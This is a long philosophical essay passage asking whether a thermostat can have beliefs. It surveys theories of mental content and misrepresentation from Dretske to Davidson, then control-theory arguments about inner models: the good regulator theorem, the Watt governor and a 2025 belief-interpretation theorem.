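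Dretske thought that even a compass has original intentionality of a modest kind, because the needle's direction depends on the magnetic pole whether or not anyone reads it. The needle is also selective in the way thoughts are, since it indicates where the pole is without indicating where the polar bears are, even if the bears are there. But *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, points out that a compass can't be mistaken. If someone brings a stronger magnet near it, the needle points to that magnet's north. The thermostat's strip may well be about a temperature without anyone's help, but it can't be mistaken either, because that temperature is the strip's own.

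### What the strip is for

Dretske's remedy, in *Misrepresentation* (1986) and later work, was to consider what a state is for. Stich explained the theory in *Building Belief* (1990). One event indicates another if it wouldn't have happened without the other, as smoke indicates fire. A state represents something if its function is to indicate that thing. Stich's simple example was the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, whose function is to indicate the temperature. When a candle heats the strip, it no longer indicates how warm the room is, but that is still its function, so it misrepresents the room.

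This gives the answer most of us expected, but only by relying on the designer's purpose. If an engineer had used the same strip to protect equipment from overheating, the candle would have caused no error. Feser (2010) describes Dretske's similar example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. We still take the ring to mean that someone has pushed the button, because the doorbell's function is to indicate this, and we gave it that function. The thermostat's mistake about the room, like that of McCarthy's electric-blanket control, therefore depends on somebody's purposes, as Searle had said.

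Dretske looked for functions that don't depend on anybody's purposes, and biological need seemed to supply them. The marine bacteria described earlier use their magnets to avoid oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby affects them as the candle affects the thermostat, and can send them up into water that kills them. The bacteria's need doesn't settle whether the magnets' function is to indicate safe water or the direction of the magnetic field. We could say that the magnets misrepresented where the safe water is, but Dretske saw that we could just as well say they did their job by correctly indicating the direction of the field, which in this spot didn't lead to safe water.

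He thought learning could help. Suppose a thermostat could detect a cold room by its strip, by frost on the window, or by the sound of chattering teeth. Its "cold" state could hardly be about the strip alone. A critic might say it was about "cold strip or frost or chattering". But if the device kept learning new signs of cold, that list would keep changing, and the cold room would be the only thing the state had indicated throughout. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argued that this appeal to learning doesn't establish that misrepresentation is possible. A critic could, for example, extend the list to everything the device might ever come to treat as a sign of cold, and then the device would never be wrong.

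Whoever is right about that, the argument does not support the claim that a standard thermostat has beliefs. The thermostat has one bimetallic strip and learns nothing, so apart from its designer's intentions, there is no reason to say that its state is about the room.

### The rat and the electrician

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske tried to show how a belief's content, or what it is about, can affect what the believer does. The difficulty is that a brain state can seem to move a hand by its chemistry alone, with its content playing no part. Similarly, a vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, not its value, so a worthless slug of the same size and weight works just as well.

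Dretske answered by asking how the state came to control behavior. In his example, a hungry rat is in a box where pressing a bar delivers food, but only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on. Before training, this state doesn't affect whether the rat presses the bar. After training, it makes the rat press the bar, and it does so because it indicates that the light is on. According to Stich's summary, indicating this has become the state's function. The state therefore represents that the light is on, and since it also helps to control what the rat does, it is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

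Dretske distinguished two causes of a thermostat's behavior. The cold is the triggering cause, which explains why the thermostat acted at three in the morning. The electrician's work is the structuring cause, which explains why it turned on the furnace instead of, say, opening the garage door, as it would have if the electrician had run the wires there. In the rat, the structuring cause is training, which works only because the light really does go with food.

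The standard thermostat fails this test because its manufacturer connected the strip to the switch on the basis of his own belief that the strip indicates temperature. If he had wrongly believed that it indicated humidity, he might have connected it just as firmly to a dehumidifier. No such belief connects the rat's brain state to its paw, and the rat would not have formed the connection if the light had gone on and off at random. In Dretske's theory, a designer's choice therefore can't substitute for learning, so the standard thermostat has no beliefs.

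A thermostat that learned which sensor to use might have beliefs on Dretske's theory. Suppose an engineer installs ten sensors around a house and lets the device try each of them, strengthening a sensor's link to the furnace whenever relying on that sensor keeps the house comfortable. The device comes to rely on a strip in the hall and ignore the one above the stove. The engineer didn't choose the hall strip and may not know that the device uses it. The rat didn't choose to like food, yet we still treat its beliefs as its own, so the engineer's choice of what counts as success doesn't seem to disqualify the device. Dretske's theory seems to give no reason to credit the rat with beliefs but not this thermostat.

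Animals that act by instinct have a weaker claim to beliefs on Dretske's view. He thought natural selection could explain why there are moths that dive when they hear a bat, but not why a particular moth is wired that way, so he didn't count the moth's inner signal as its reason for diving. Infants can have beliefs on his view, because they learn by association almost from birth.

Stich's main objection was that learning doesn't determine what a state is about. In his version of the rat's box, the experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food. The rat's brain state therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, that pressing the bar will produce Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Stich had no idea which of these it was the state's function to indicate. He thought the problem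 also arose outside laboratories. A dog called Fido has a master who fumbles with the lock when drunk and also beats him when drunk, so Fido hides in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Fido's state could be about the noise, the drunkenness or the coming beating.

The thermostat doesn't have this problem, because its manufacturer can state that the strip measures the temperature of the air in the room, whereas no one has specified what the rat's internal states represent. So a designed device can have more exact content than an animal with a better claim to real beliefs. But the device's content is exact only because the manufacturer's thoughts are, and a theory of belief has to explain those thoughts too.

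### Looking at how the state is used

Dretske's theory begins with reliable correlation, which may have been a mistake. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function to produce representation fails. One difficulty is that a state can represent something that is usually absent when the state occurs. DeLancey's lecture notes on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, give the example of very cautious warning signals, which animals make even when there is no danger. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is wrong nearly every time, but its alarm still represents danger.

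Millikan's own theory, summarized in *Biosemantics* (1989), explains what a state represents by how a creature uses it instead of by what produces it. She called the part of the system that responds to a representation its "consumer". In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau explains the idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. One call makes them run into the trees, which is the right response to a leopard, and another makes them look up, which is the right response to an eagle. Each call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive, whatever made the caller call.

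This theory explains the error in the candle case. When the contact opens, the furnace turns off. This is supposed to prevent overheating, and does so only if the room is warm, not just the strip. So the open contact represents the room as warm, which is false at 17 °C. Likewise, the bacteria's magnets represent oxygen-free water rather than magnetism, because the water is what keeps the bacteria alive.

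But the thermostat's state is about the room only if turning off the furnace has the right sort of function. In teleological theories, a thing's function is generally what it was selected for, by natural selection or some other natural process, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. DeLancey notes that Millikan sometimes speaks of design as well. The first thermostat could get its function only from its inventor's intentions. Modern ones also have something like a history of selection, because manufacturers copied the designs that kept rooms comfortable and dropped the others. People did the selecting, but people also chose which foxhounds to breed, and we don't think a foxhound smells a fox only in the sense its breeder intended.

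Dennett went further and denied that there is an important difference between designed and natural functions. He imagined a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Its owner takes it to Panama, where it also accepts quarter-balboas because it can't distinguish them from quarters. The first time it accepts a balboa, it makes a mistake. Once somebody has installed it to sell drinks for balboas, accepting one is correct, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that what our own states are about depends on their use in the same way, with natural selection in place of the owner. That inference seems hasty, because the owner can change what the machine detects by changing his mind about what it is for, whereas a biologist's opinion about what a frog's eye is for doesn't affect what the frog sees.

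A designer's choice can therefore give a state a function, and generations of copying may give it one that no longer depends on what anybody thinks. But Millikan distinguished simple representations from human beliefs, so a function alone doesn't show that the thermostat has beliefs. A honeybee's dance is both a report of where the nectar is and a command to fly there, with no division between the two. The thermostat's switch could be like this, which would explain why it was so hard to say whether it was a report or a command. Unlike the thermostat's single bit, human beliefs can be stored for later use, figure in inferences, and contradict one another.

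Both Dretske and Millikan make belief depend on history. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of him, which walks home and talks to his friends. The copy has learned nothing and has not been shaped by selection, so on these theories it has no beliefs, at least until it has existed for a while. Few people mind if a thermostat formed by chance never counts as wrong about the temperature, but it is harder to accept that Davidson's double has no beliefs when he would complain in good English that he was cold. Millikan accepted this consequence. She had never claimed to be analysing what people ordinarily mean, and she wrote that the ultimate defence of a definition like hers could only be a series of examples of its usefulness. That defence is fair in biology, but less satisfying when the question is whether Davidson's double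 believes anything.

Theories like Dretske's and Millikan's also have trouble allowing for consistent mistakes, because on these theories what a state is about depends on what it responded to, or was useful for, when things went well. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that objects might have no colours, in which case our experiences of colour misrepresent the world in the same way every time. A thermostat whose factory printed the dial two degrees out is also always wrong, but we can easily say so because the manufacturer meant it to be right.

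Philosophers still disagree about how much these theories achieved. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, who considered it accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post nonetheless credits Dretske, Millikan and Fodor with important progress.

### Fodor on paramecia and crumpled shirts

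In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), Fodor tried to block a slippery slope. If we explain human behaviour by inner representations, it may seem that we should explain the behaviour of paramecia in the same way. Paramecia are single-celled creatures that swim in ponds and respond to things such as light. To separate the two cases, Fodor asked what kinds of properties a creature can respond to.

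Properties such as temperature and mass appear in laws of nature, but the property of being a crumpled shirt does not. Crumpled shirts come in every colour and material, and no law connects being one with anything that happens in an eye or a brain. Yet people notice crumpled shirts and pick them up. Fodor argued that we can do this only by detecting other properties, such as edges and colours, and inferring that there is a shirt. To draw that inference, we need inner states that represent the evidence and the conclusion. A paramecium needs no representations to respond to light, because a law connects the light with its movement.

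The standard thermostat fails this test. The formula for the expansion of metals, which we used to calculate how the strip bends, is the sort of law that makes representations unnecessary. For Fodor, the candle doesn't make the thermostat misrepresent the room, because the thermostat doesn't represent anything. Being too cold for people is a property that appears in no law of physics, so a thermostat that responded to it might pass. But the standard thermostat responds to the temperature, not to people's comfort. If everyone in the room put on a coat, it would go on calling for heat at the same temperature as before.

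Dogs and infants do much better, because a dog recognizes its owner and an infant recognizes its mother, though there are no scientific laws about owners or mothers. Dennett's improved thermostat, which detects when people are huddled and shivering, also does better.

If Fodor is right about how we recognize shirts, we can explain the behaviour without mentioning shirts, by saying which edges and colours the eye detects and what the brain does next. The test then seems to depend on which description we prefer. For example, a coin slot accepts quarters, but no law of nature mentions quarters, because being a quarter partly depends on who minted the coin. Fodor could reply that the slot really responds to size and weight, which is why it accepts slugs. But people also mistake other things for shirts. If there is a difference, it must be that we can use many kinds of evidence to decide what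 something is, and correct one kind by another. In that case, inference is what matters, and the lack of a law is only a sign of it.

### States that lead to only one thing

Stich (1978) had made inference central eight years earlier, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. He contrasted beliefs with "subdoxastic" states (from the Greek word for belief), which help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves.

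One of Stich's examples came from the psychologist Bela Julesz, who showed each of a person's eyes the same random pattern of dots, but with one section shifted sideways for one eye. People saw that section floating in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have measured the shift, but they didn't know there was one. In another experiment, men found a girl more attractive in a photograph where the experimenter had enlarged her pupils, and they generally couldn't say how it differed from the original. Something in them had registered the size of her pupils, but Stich was reluctant to say that they believed her pupils were larger.

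He gave two reasons why such states aren't beliefs. People can normally become conscious of their beliefs and report them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain grammatical rule, then Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If you also believe that English has the rule, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in the part of your brain that processes speech, you won't draw that conclusion, even though you follow the rule whenever you talk.

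The thermostat's switch leads to no conclusions, so it is more isolated than any of these states. Someone who thinks thermostats have beliefs can't easily call this test human-centred, because it also excludes some states inside human heads.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman had set a much lower standard for belief. He thought we infer how far away things are from stimulation of the retina, and that we use this stimulation as we use beliefs in inference, so there was some reason to call it belief. If he was right, the bend of a metal strip might be a more plausible candidate for belief. Stich agreed that inference may extend down to the retina, but he took this to show that states other than beliefs can take part in it. He said the dispute wasn't just about words, because if "belief" covered all these states, psychologists would need a new word for the ones that are conscious and well connected.

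Whether infants and animals pass Stich's test depends on whether we use the half about reporting beliefs or the half about inferential connections between them. He observed that toddlers can agree with a statement they believe but often can't answer the question "Do you believe that?" Infants and dogs can't report anything, but they may draw simple inferences, and inferential connection comes in degrees. When Stich wrote about animals directly, he said the issue was whether our concept of belief properly applies to them, not what animals are like.

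Human beliefs aren't perfectly connected either. Someone may know that her clock is ten minutes slow and that her train leaves at nine, but fail to put the two together and miss the train. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states we express in words are less sophisticated than philosophers have supposed, that other states are more sophisticated, and that both fall short of standards such as Stich's. This is a good reason not to require complete integration, but not a reason to attribute beliefs to a device whose state has no inferential connections at all.

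### Thoughts that come apart

Gareth Evans thought that a believer must also be able to recombine the parts of its thoughts. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he proposed the Generality Constraint: if someone can think that a is F and that b is G, he must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, if Anna can think that the bedroom is cold and that the soup is salty, she must also be able to think that the soup is cold. Evans limited this to combinations that make sense, which excludes thoughts such as "the bedroom is divisible by three". He had in mind separate abilities, such as thinking about the soup and knowing what it is for something to be cold, which a thinker can use together or apart. Unlike Fodor, he didn't suppose that thoughts must be made of inner sentences.

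He had made a related point in a 1981 article. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food has a disposition that serves only to keep it away from that food. A man who believes that the food is poisonous can use his belief in any number of projects. He may avoid the food too, but he may also feed it to an enemy, warn a friend, or eat it because he wants to die.

The standard thermostat's state serves only one project. It also has no parts to rearrange, since McCarthy had granted that the structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the device. Even if the candle makes the open contact false, that state isn't a thought that uses the concept of a room.

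A device that does slightly better is easy to build. It has one sensor in the hall, another in the bedroom, and a single circuit that tests whichever sensor it is connected to for cold or heat. It can register that the hall is cold or hot, and that the bedroom is cold or hot. It therefore satisfies Evans's condition for two subjects and two predicates, though it is hardly more of a believer than the thermostat. The condition becomes demanding only when a system has many concepts, and Evans's reason for it doesn't determine how many.

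Many animals would probably fail Evans's test. A monkey may recognize that one rival outranks another, yet be unable to think about either rival in all the ways it can think about fruit. Evans still held that we share with such animals an informational system, including perception and memory, that is more primitive than belief. A perception can have content, and so be right or wrong, even if the perceiver has no concepts to express it.

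### Davidson on dogs, missiles and surprise

Davidson set the highest standard, first arguing in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that only creatures with language can have thoughts. *Rational Animals* (1982) begins with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat, which runs toward an oak but swerves and goes up a maple. The dog barks up the oak. Malcolm thought anyone watching would rightly say the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

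Davidson asked whether a dog that believes the cat went up the oak also believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which the oak happens to be. A person might hold one of these beliefs without the other, but it is hard to make sense of the question for a dog. It is also unclear whether the dog thinks of the oak as a tree at all, since that would require many general beliefs, for example that trees grow, need water and can burn. There is no fixed list, but without a good number of such beliefs there is no reason to say that the dog's belief is about a tree.

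This problem is worse for the thermostat than for the dog, because believing that the room is too cold requires a background of beliefs about rooms and cold, and the thermostat has none. Davidson discussed a similar device, a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might have no better way to explain its movements than to say that it wants to destroy an airplane. He might be justified in saying so, but he would be wrong. Davidson thought he himself knew better because he knew that people with that desire had built the missile, not because he knew how it worked. On this point he was closer to Searle than to Dennett. But he allowed that animals are far more like us than missiles are, and that we often have no better way to explain what animals do than to attribute beliefs and desires to them.

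Davidson admitted that the argument from networks shows only that there probably can't be much thought without language, so he added an argument from surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find none. Davidson held that to be surprised, you must realize that your old belief was false, as well as change it. That realization is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief, and with it the idea that the truth doesn't depend on what you think. He argued that having any belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have that stock without being open to such surprises.

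When the candle is taken away, the strip cools from 22 °C to 17 °C, the contact closes and the furnace comes on. The thermostat has gone from a wrong state to a right one, but the same thing would have happened if the room had been at 22 °C and had cooled. Nothing in the device distinguishes discovering an error from detecting a change in the room. This may be the best short statement of what the thermostat lacks, and it is useful even if Davidson was wrong about language.

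His last step was to argue that only language gives us the idea of objective truth. If he were bolted to the earth, he wrote, he could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance. To measure that, he would have to look from another place. Similarly, he thought, two creatures who talk about an object can compare their reactions to it, and so come to think of it as something either of them could be wrong about. He called this triangulation, and conceded that it was an analogy and that he didn't know how to prove the point. *Communication and Rational Responsiveness* (2007) identifies two controversial premises in the argument: that thought requires the concept of objectivity, and that this concept requires linguistic communication with somebody else.

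Davidson accepted that the conclusion excludes snails, dogs and human infants along with thermostats. He wrote that a week-old baby is not a rational creature, though it will probably become one. He granted that the charge of human-centredness was fair, but said it should be directed at our concepts, which he was only describing. He also saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts.

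Evidence from child psychology makes Davidson's position difficult. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, asks what he meant by "the concept of belief". If it means understanding that other people can have false beliefs, children don't have it until about age four, on the usual tests. But two-year-olds say things such as "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they believe what they say. Some newer experiments seem to show that much younger infants understand false beliefs. If those are right, the concept doesn't require language, and Davidson's argument still fails.

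If he meant only the ability to notice that the world isn't as one took it to be, Roskies thinks infants have that too. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then added a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. They seem to have expected two and been surprised.

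Davidson could reply that the infants were only startled, since he had distinguished being startled from being surprised. This reply has some force, because an engineer could give a thermostat a second strip across the room and a red light that comes on whenever the two strips register different temperatures. A candle near one strip would turn on the light, but we wouldn't say the thermostat was surprised. So looking longer at an unexpected result doesn't by itself show that an infant thinks "I was wrong". But infants react this way to missing toys, impossible sums and much else, while the thermostat's light responds to one kind of mismatch that its maker anticipated.

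In *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson admitted that we have many vocabularies for describing mindless nature and one for thought and intentional action, but none for what lies between them. A child who has learned to say a few words at the right moments falls somewhere between the two.

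## The dispute since 1995 over whether a regulator needs an inner model

Before asking whether the standard thermostat believes that the room is cold, we can ask whether anything in it represents the room. Fodor thought nothing in it does, while on Dretske's and Millikan's theories the answer depends on what its parts are for. Engineers and cognitive scientists have separately argued about whether a device can control something without containing a model of it. If no device can, then every working thermostat contains a model of its room, which would be a good first step towards showing that it has beliefs.

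In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the centrifugal governor controls a steam engine's speed without representing it, and that brains may work in a similar way. But in 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had published a theorem whose title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," seemed to rule this out.

### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, treated regulation as a contest between a regulator and the system it controls. The system produces an event s, the regulator produces an event r, and a fixed rule ψ turns the pair into an outcome, z = ψ(r, s). Each s has a known probability. The regulator does well if the outcome varies little, and Conant and Ashby measured this variation by its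 entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z and the sum runs over all outcomes. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the probability spreads more evenly over different outcomes. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

Suppose a room is cold on half of all mornings and warm on the other half. Heating makes a cold room comfortable and a warm room stuffy. Without heat, a cold room stays chilly and a warm room stays comfortable. A regulator that heats the room exactly when it is cold makes it comfortable every morning, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. If the regulator instead tosses a coin on cold mornings to decide whether to heat, the room is comfortable three times in four and chilly otherwise, so the entropy is 0.81 bits.

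The proof generalizes from cases like the coin. Suppose that in some state s a regulator sometimes does one thing and sometimes another, and that the two actions lead to different outcomes. It could then choose more often the action whose outcome is already the commoner one overall. That would make the outcomes more lopsided and lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its actions in a given state only if they all lead to the same outcome, and then the variation is pointless. If we remove it, the regulator has exactly one action for each state, so its action is a function h of the state of the system. (The proof assumes, to keep things simple, that all optimal regulators produce the same probabilities of outcomes.)

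Conant and Ashby called a regulator of this sort a model of the system. They acknowledged that other regulators could be just as successful, but said they were unnecessarily complex. They also concluded that the brain must model its environment, and wrote that this could no longer be questioned.

### How little "model" means in the theorem

For the heater, the function h maps a cold room to "heat" and a warm room to "don't heat." This is a list of instructions that contains no information about how fast the room cools or how heat affects it. If every morning were cold, the simplest optimal regulator would be a heater that was always on, and it too would count as a model of the room.

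Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought that Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematical paper he had seen. He pointed out that the proof lets the regulator's action depend directly on the system's state, as though the regulator observed that state perfectly. A device that only passed on its input could then count as a model of something very complicated. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* concludes that the theorem is correct but trivial.

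The measure of success is also odd, because it depends only on how little the temperature varies. A device that kept a room at exactly 45 °C all winter would achieve the best possible score, an entropy of zero, while a standard thermostat that lets the room drift between 19 and 21 °C would do worse.

If we describe the room only by its temperature, the standard thermostat isn't a model of it even in this thin sense. At 20 °C its furnace may be either off or on, so its action isn't a function of temperature. Conant and Ashby allowed for regulators with memory, provided that one defines the sets of events suitably. If we define the state of the room as its temperature together with the limit it last crossed, the action is a function of that state, but only because we have included the thermostat's one bit of memory in our description of the room.

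Conant and Ashby thought poorly of regulators that wait for an error before acting, as the standard thermostat does. They preferred regulators that act in advance, and gave the cow as an example. Part of a cow's brain raises heat production when its blood cools, but if ice-cold air hits the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its temperature rises without falling first. To act in advance, a regulator needs some equivalent of the information that cold air outside will cool what is inside. The standard thermostat doesn't need this information, because it waits until the room has cooled.

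### The Watt governor

A steam engine in an eighteenth-century cotton mill slowed down when workers connected more machines to it and sped up when they disconnected them, but the work needed a steady speed. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), van Gelder described two ways to keep the speed steady. One was a computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to open or close the steam valve, adjust the valve, and start again. It would work throughout with symbols that stood for speeds and pressures.

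James Watt's governor does none of this. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel, and two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and upward, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. As the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. The arms obey the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

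Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, t is time, and ω is the engine's speed. The gearing constant n is the number of spindle turns per engine turn, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r measures the friction in the hinges. The left-hand side is the arms' angular acceleration. The first term on the right is the outward swing produced by the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity back toward the spindle, and the third is the friction that slows the arms. A second equation gives the rate at which ω changes, which depends on the valve and therefore on θ.

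Suppose the arms are 30 cm long. When the spindle turns steadily at 60 revolutions a minute, the arms settle at about 34 degrees, where the first two terms cancel. At 66 revolutions they settle at about 47 degrees. Below about 55 revolutions they hang straight down, however slowly the engine is running.

Van Gelder gave several reasons for denying that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. We can explain what the governor does with equations that don't refer to representation. The angle does correlate with the speed, but many things correlate with one another, and this correlation is exact only when the engine runs steadily. If the speed suddenly rises from 60 to 66 revolutions, the arms take time to swing out, and in the meantime they are at the wrong angle. His main reason was that the speed and the angle are each changing the other at every moment, a relationship he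 thought too subtle to describe as one thing standing in for another.

But mutual influence doesn't seem to rule out representation. A driver adjusts her speed according to the speedometer, and the needle moves with her speed, but it still shows how fast she is going. *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) objects that people have relied too much on their intuitions about simple devices such as the governor, and suggests considering the MONIAC instead, a hydraulic computer in which water flowing between tanks modelled money flowing through an economy. The flows changed continuously and affected one another, yet the water in a tank stood for a sum of money, if only because economists had built the machine that way.

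### Standing in and passing on

William Bechtel replied to van Gelder in 1998 that the angle of the governor's arms does stand in for the engine's speed. On his view, a representation needs something that it represents and something that uses it, and the governor has both, because the valve mechanism uses the arms to respond to the speed. To explain why Watt put the arms there, we have to say not only how they move but also that the valve needs to respond to the engine's speed, that speed can't pull on a valve, and that the arms turn the speed into something that can. A defender of this view can also say that when the arms lag behind the engine, they briefly misrepresent its speed.

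William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), thought such a standard was too easy to meet. He argued that if we call something a representation, we should be able to say what it does as a representation that a mere link in a causal chain wouldn't do. His example was the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and the gun fires because the pin moves. Its designer put it there for this reason, much as training recruits an indicator in Dretske's theory. But nobody thinks the pin represents the finger on the trigger.

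The governor is like the gun in this respect. "The arms rise when the engine speeds up, and this closes the valve" explains its behaviour just as well as "the arms represent the engine's speed to the valve". Bechtel was right that an explanation of the governor needs to mention why Watt wanted the arms there, but an explanation of the gun also needs to mention why the gunsmith wanted the pin.

The standard thermostat differs from the governor in ways that weaken van Gelder's main argument. The governor's arms affect the engine continuously, but the thermostat's strip affects the room only when it switches the furnace on or off, twice in each cycle. The thermostat also has a separate dial for the desired temperature, so it looks more like van Gelder's computational governor, which measures, compares and then acts. Finally, the thermostat's switch stores one bit of memory by staying in position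 while the temperature changes, and the governor has no such switch.

None of this answers Ramsey's objection. Cold air acts on the furnace through the strip and the contact, just as a finger acts on the cartridge through the trigger and the firing pin. Even the bit of memory has a counterpart in the gun, because a cocked hammer stays cocked after the thumb has gone, yet we wouldn't say that the hammer represents the thumb.

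Ramsey did accept inner representations that work like maps or scale models, which a system can use in place of the thing they stand for. A thermostat could have one. Suppose the owner wants the room at 20 °C by 7:00 in the morning, and overnight the room is at 15 °C and the air outside is at 5 °C. The thermostat stores the furnace's strength, 6 °C an hour, and the house's cooling time, eight hours. It puts these into the equation we used for the 93-minute cycle, calculates that the room will take about 68 minutes to warm up, and starts the furnace at 5:52.

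To explain why the furnace starts at 5:52, we have to say that one of the stored numbers stands for how slowly the house loses heat. The temperature of the strip can't explain it, since the room was just as cold an hour earlier. The stored number can be wrong. If the owner insulates the loft and the true cooling time rises to twelve hours, the room will be ready about seven minutes early, and a thermostat that then raised its stored number would be correcting a mistake about the house. This thermostat may not have beliefs, but it has an inner model in a sense that the standard thermostat does not.

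### When a regulator has to keep a model

The thermostat that starts early has a model because its designer gave it one. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that a good regulator must have one, whoever designed it. Wentworth thought that their proof, once repaired, showed only that a simple optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose its action. The regulator might get the same results without working out the state, so he looked for conditions under which it would have to contain a model.

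In his version, the regulator receives information in two parts. After the first part, it keeps as little as it can without doing worse later. The second part determines which of many jobs it has to do. The regulator aims for the best average results rather than the least variation.

A house controller with very little memory might read a barometer and an outdoor thermometer at ten in the evening but not be given its task until six the next morning. The task may be to protect the water pipes from frost or to decide whether to open the greenhouse. If protecting the pipes costs £35 and a burst pipe costs £100, the controller should protect them when the chance of frost is above 35 per cent, so its memory must distinguish an evening when the chance was 30 per cent from one when it was 40. Other tasks will depend on other differences. If every pair of weather estimates calls for different actions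 in at least one possible task, the controller has to preserve every difference between estimates.

The controller also has a reason to store nothing else. If two evenings have different barometer readings but the same chances for the weather, storing the difference would waste memory. The information it keeps overnight is therefore equivalent to a list of the probabilities of each kind of weather, given what it has observed, though the list can be encoded in any way. Wentworth had found conditions under which "model" means something close to what people ordinarily mean by it.

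The standard thermostat doesn't meet these conditions. Turning the dial does change its task, but the strip always responds to the current temperature, so the thermostat doesn't need to store an earlier one. It does store one bit of information, which prevents it from switching too often.

### Beliefs for a thermostat and a doorstop

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates, but they didn't claim to have found those beliefs inside the regulator.

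Their agent and its environment each have a set of states, and the agent's inner state x determines what it does. At each step, the agent acts, the environment changes from one state y to another and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent changes its own state in response. Nothing happens at random. An observer chooses a good set G of combinations (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a nonempty subset R that agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

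The set R provides the beliefs. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

For these beliefs to change sensibly, the agent's new belief after each action and sensor reading must include every state of the environment that is still possible, given what it believed before. The new belief may include other states too, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. They proved that the beliefs meet this requirement exactly when agent and environment never leave R. Because R lies inside G, the agent always believes that its goal is satisfied.

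We can work this out for the standard thermostat in the room described earlier. Each step lasts one minute, and the good set contains every temperature from 18.5 to 21.5 °C. The room warms by about 0.07 °C per minute with the furnace on and cools by about 0.03 °C per minute with it off. One suitable R pairs the closed switch with temperatures from 18.9 to 21 °C and the open switch with temperatures from 19 to 21.1 °C. If the system starts with a combination in R, every later combination is also in R.

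So when the switch is closed, the thermostat believes that the room is between 18.9 and 21 °C. When the switch is open, it believes that the room is between 19 and 21.1 °C. These beliefs are almost the same, and neither is McCarthy's "The room is too cold". If "too cold" means outside the good set, a successful regulator can never have such a belief on this interpretation, because it always believes that conditions are within that set. This is an odd result for a theory meant to explain why the thermostat turns on the heat.

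The interpretation allows false beliefs because an agent's beliefs can be about an environment other than the one it is in. We can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing that it is in a room without candles. If a child holds a candle under it in a 17 °C room, the switch opens and the thermostat falsely believes that the room is at 19 °C or above. But it is wrong about the room only because we chose a room without candles as the environment its beliefs are about.

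Virgo and colleagues also applied their theorem to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its one belief never changes, though that belief may be a complicated one about all the conditions in which the door stays open. They called this interpretation trivial and contrasted the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she finds clues and rules out suspects. The thermostat's interpretation is only slightly less trivial than the doorstop's, since its two beliefs differ by a tenth of a degree at each end. Virgo and colleagues didn't offer a way to remove the trivial parts of an interpretation and keep the rest.

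Virgo and colleagues were inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, but their theorem omits his test of whether an interpretation helps us predict anything, which he used to exclude the lectern. They also stressed that the observer has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, what its goal is, and how it achieves that goal. Searle could accept the whole theorem, since he had always said that people can describe thermostats this way. Virgo and colleagues suggested that numerical measures might one day show some of these choices to be better than others, or that biology might give a reason to choose staying alive as the goal. Neither suggestion obviously strengthens the case for the thermostat, which isn't alive.

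### Agents that can pursue many goals

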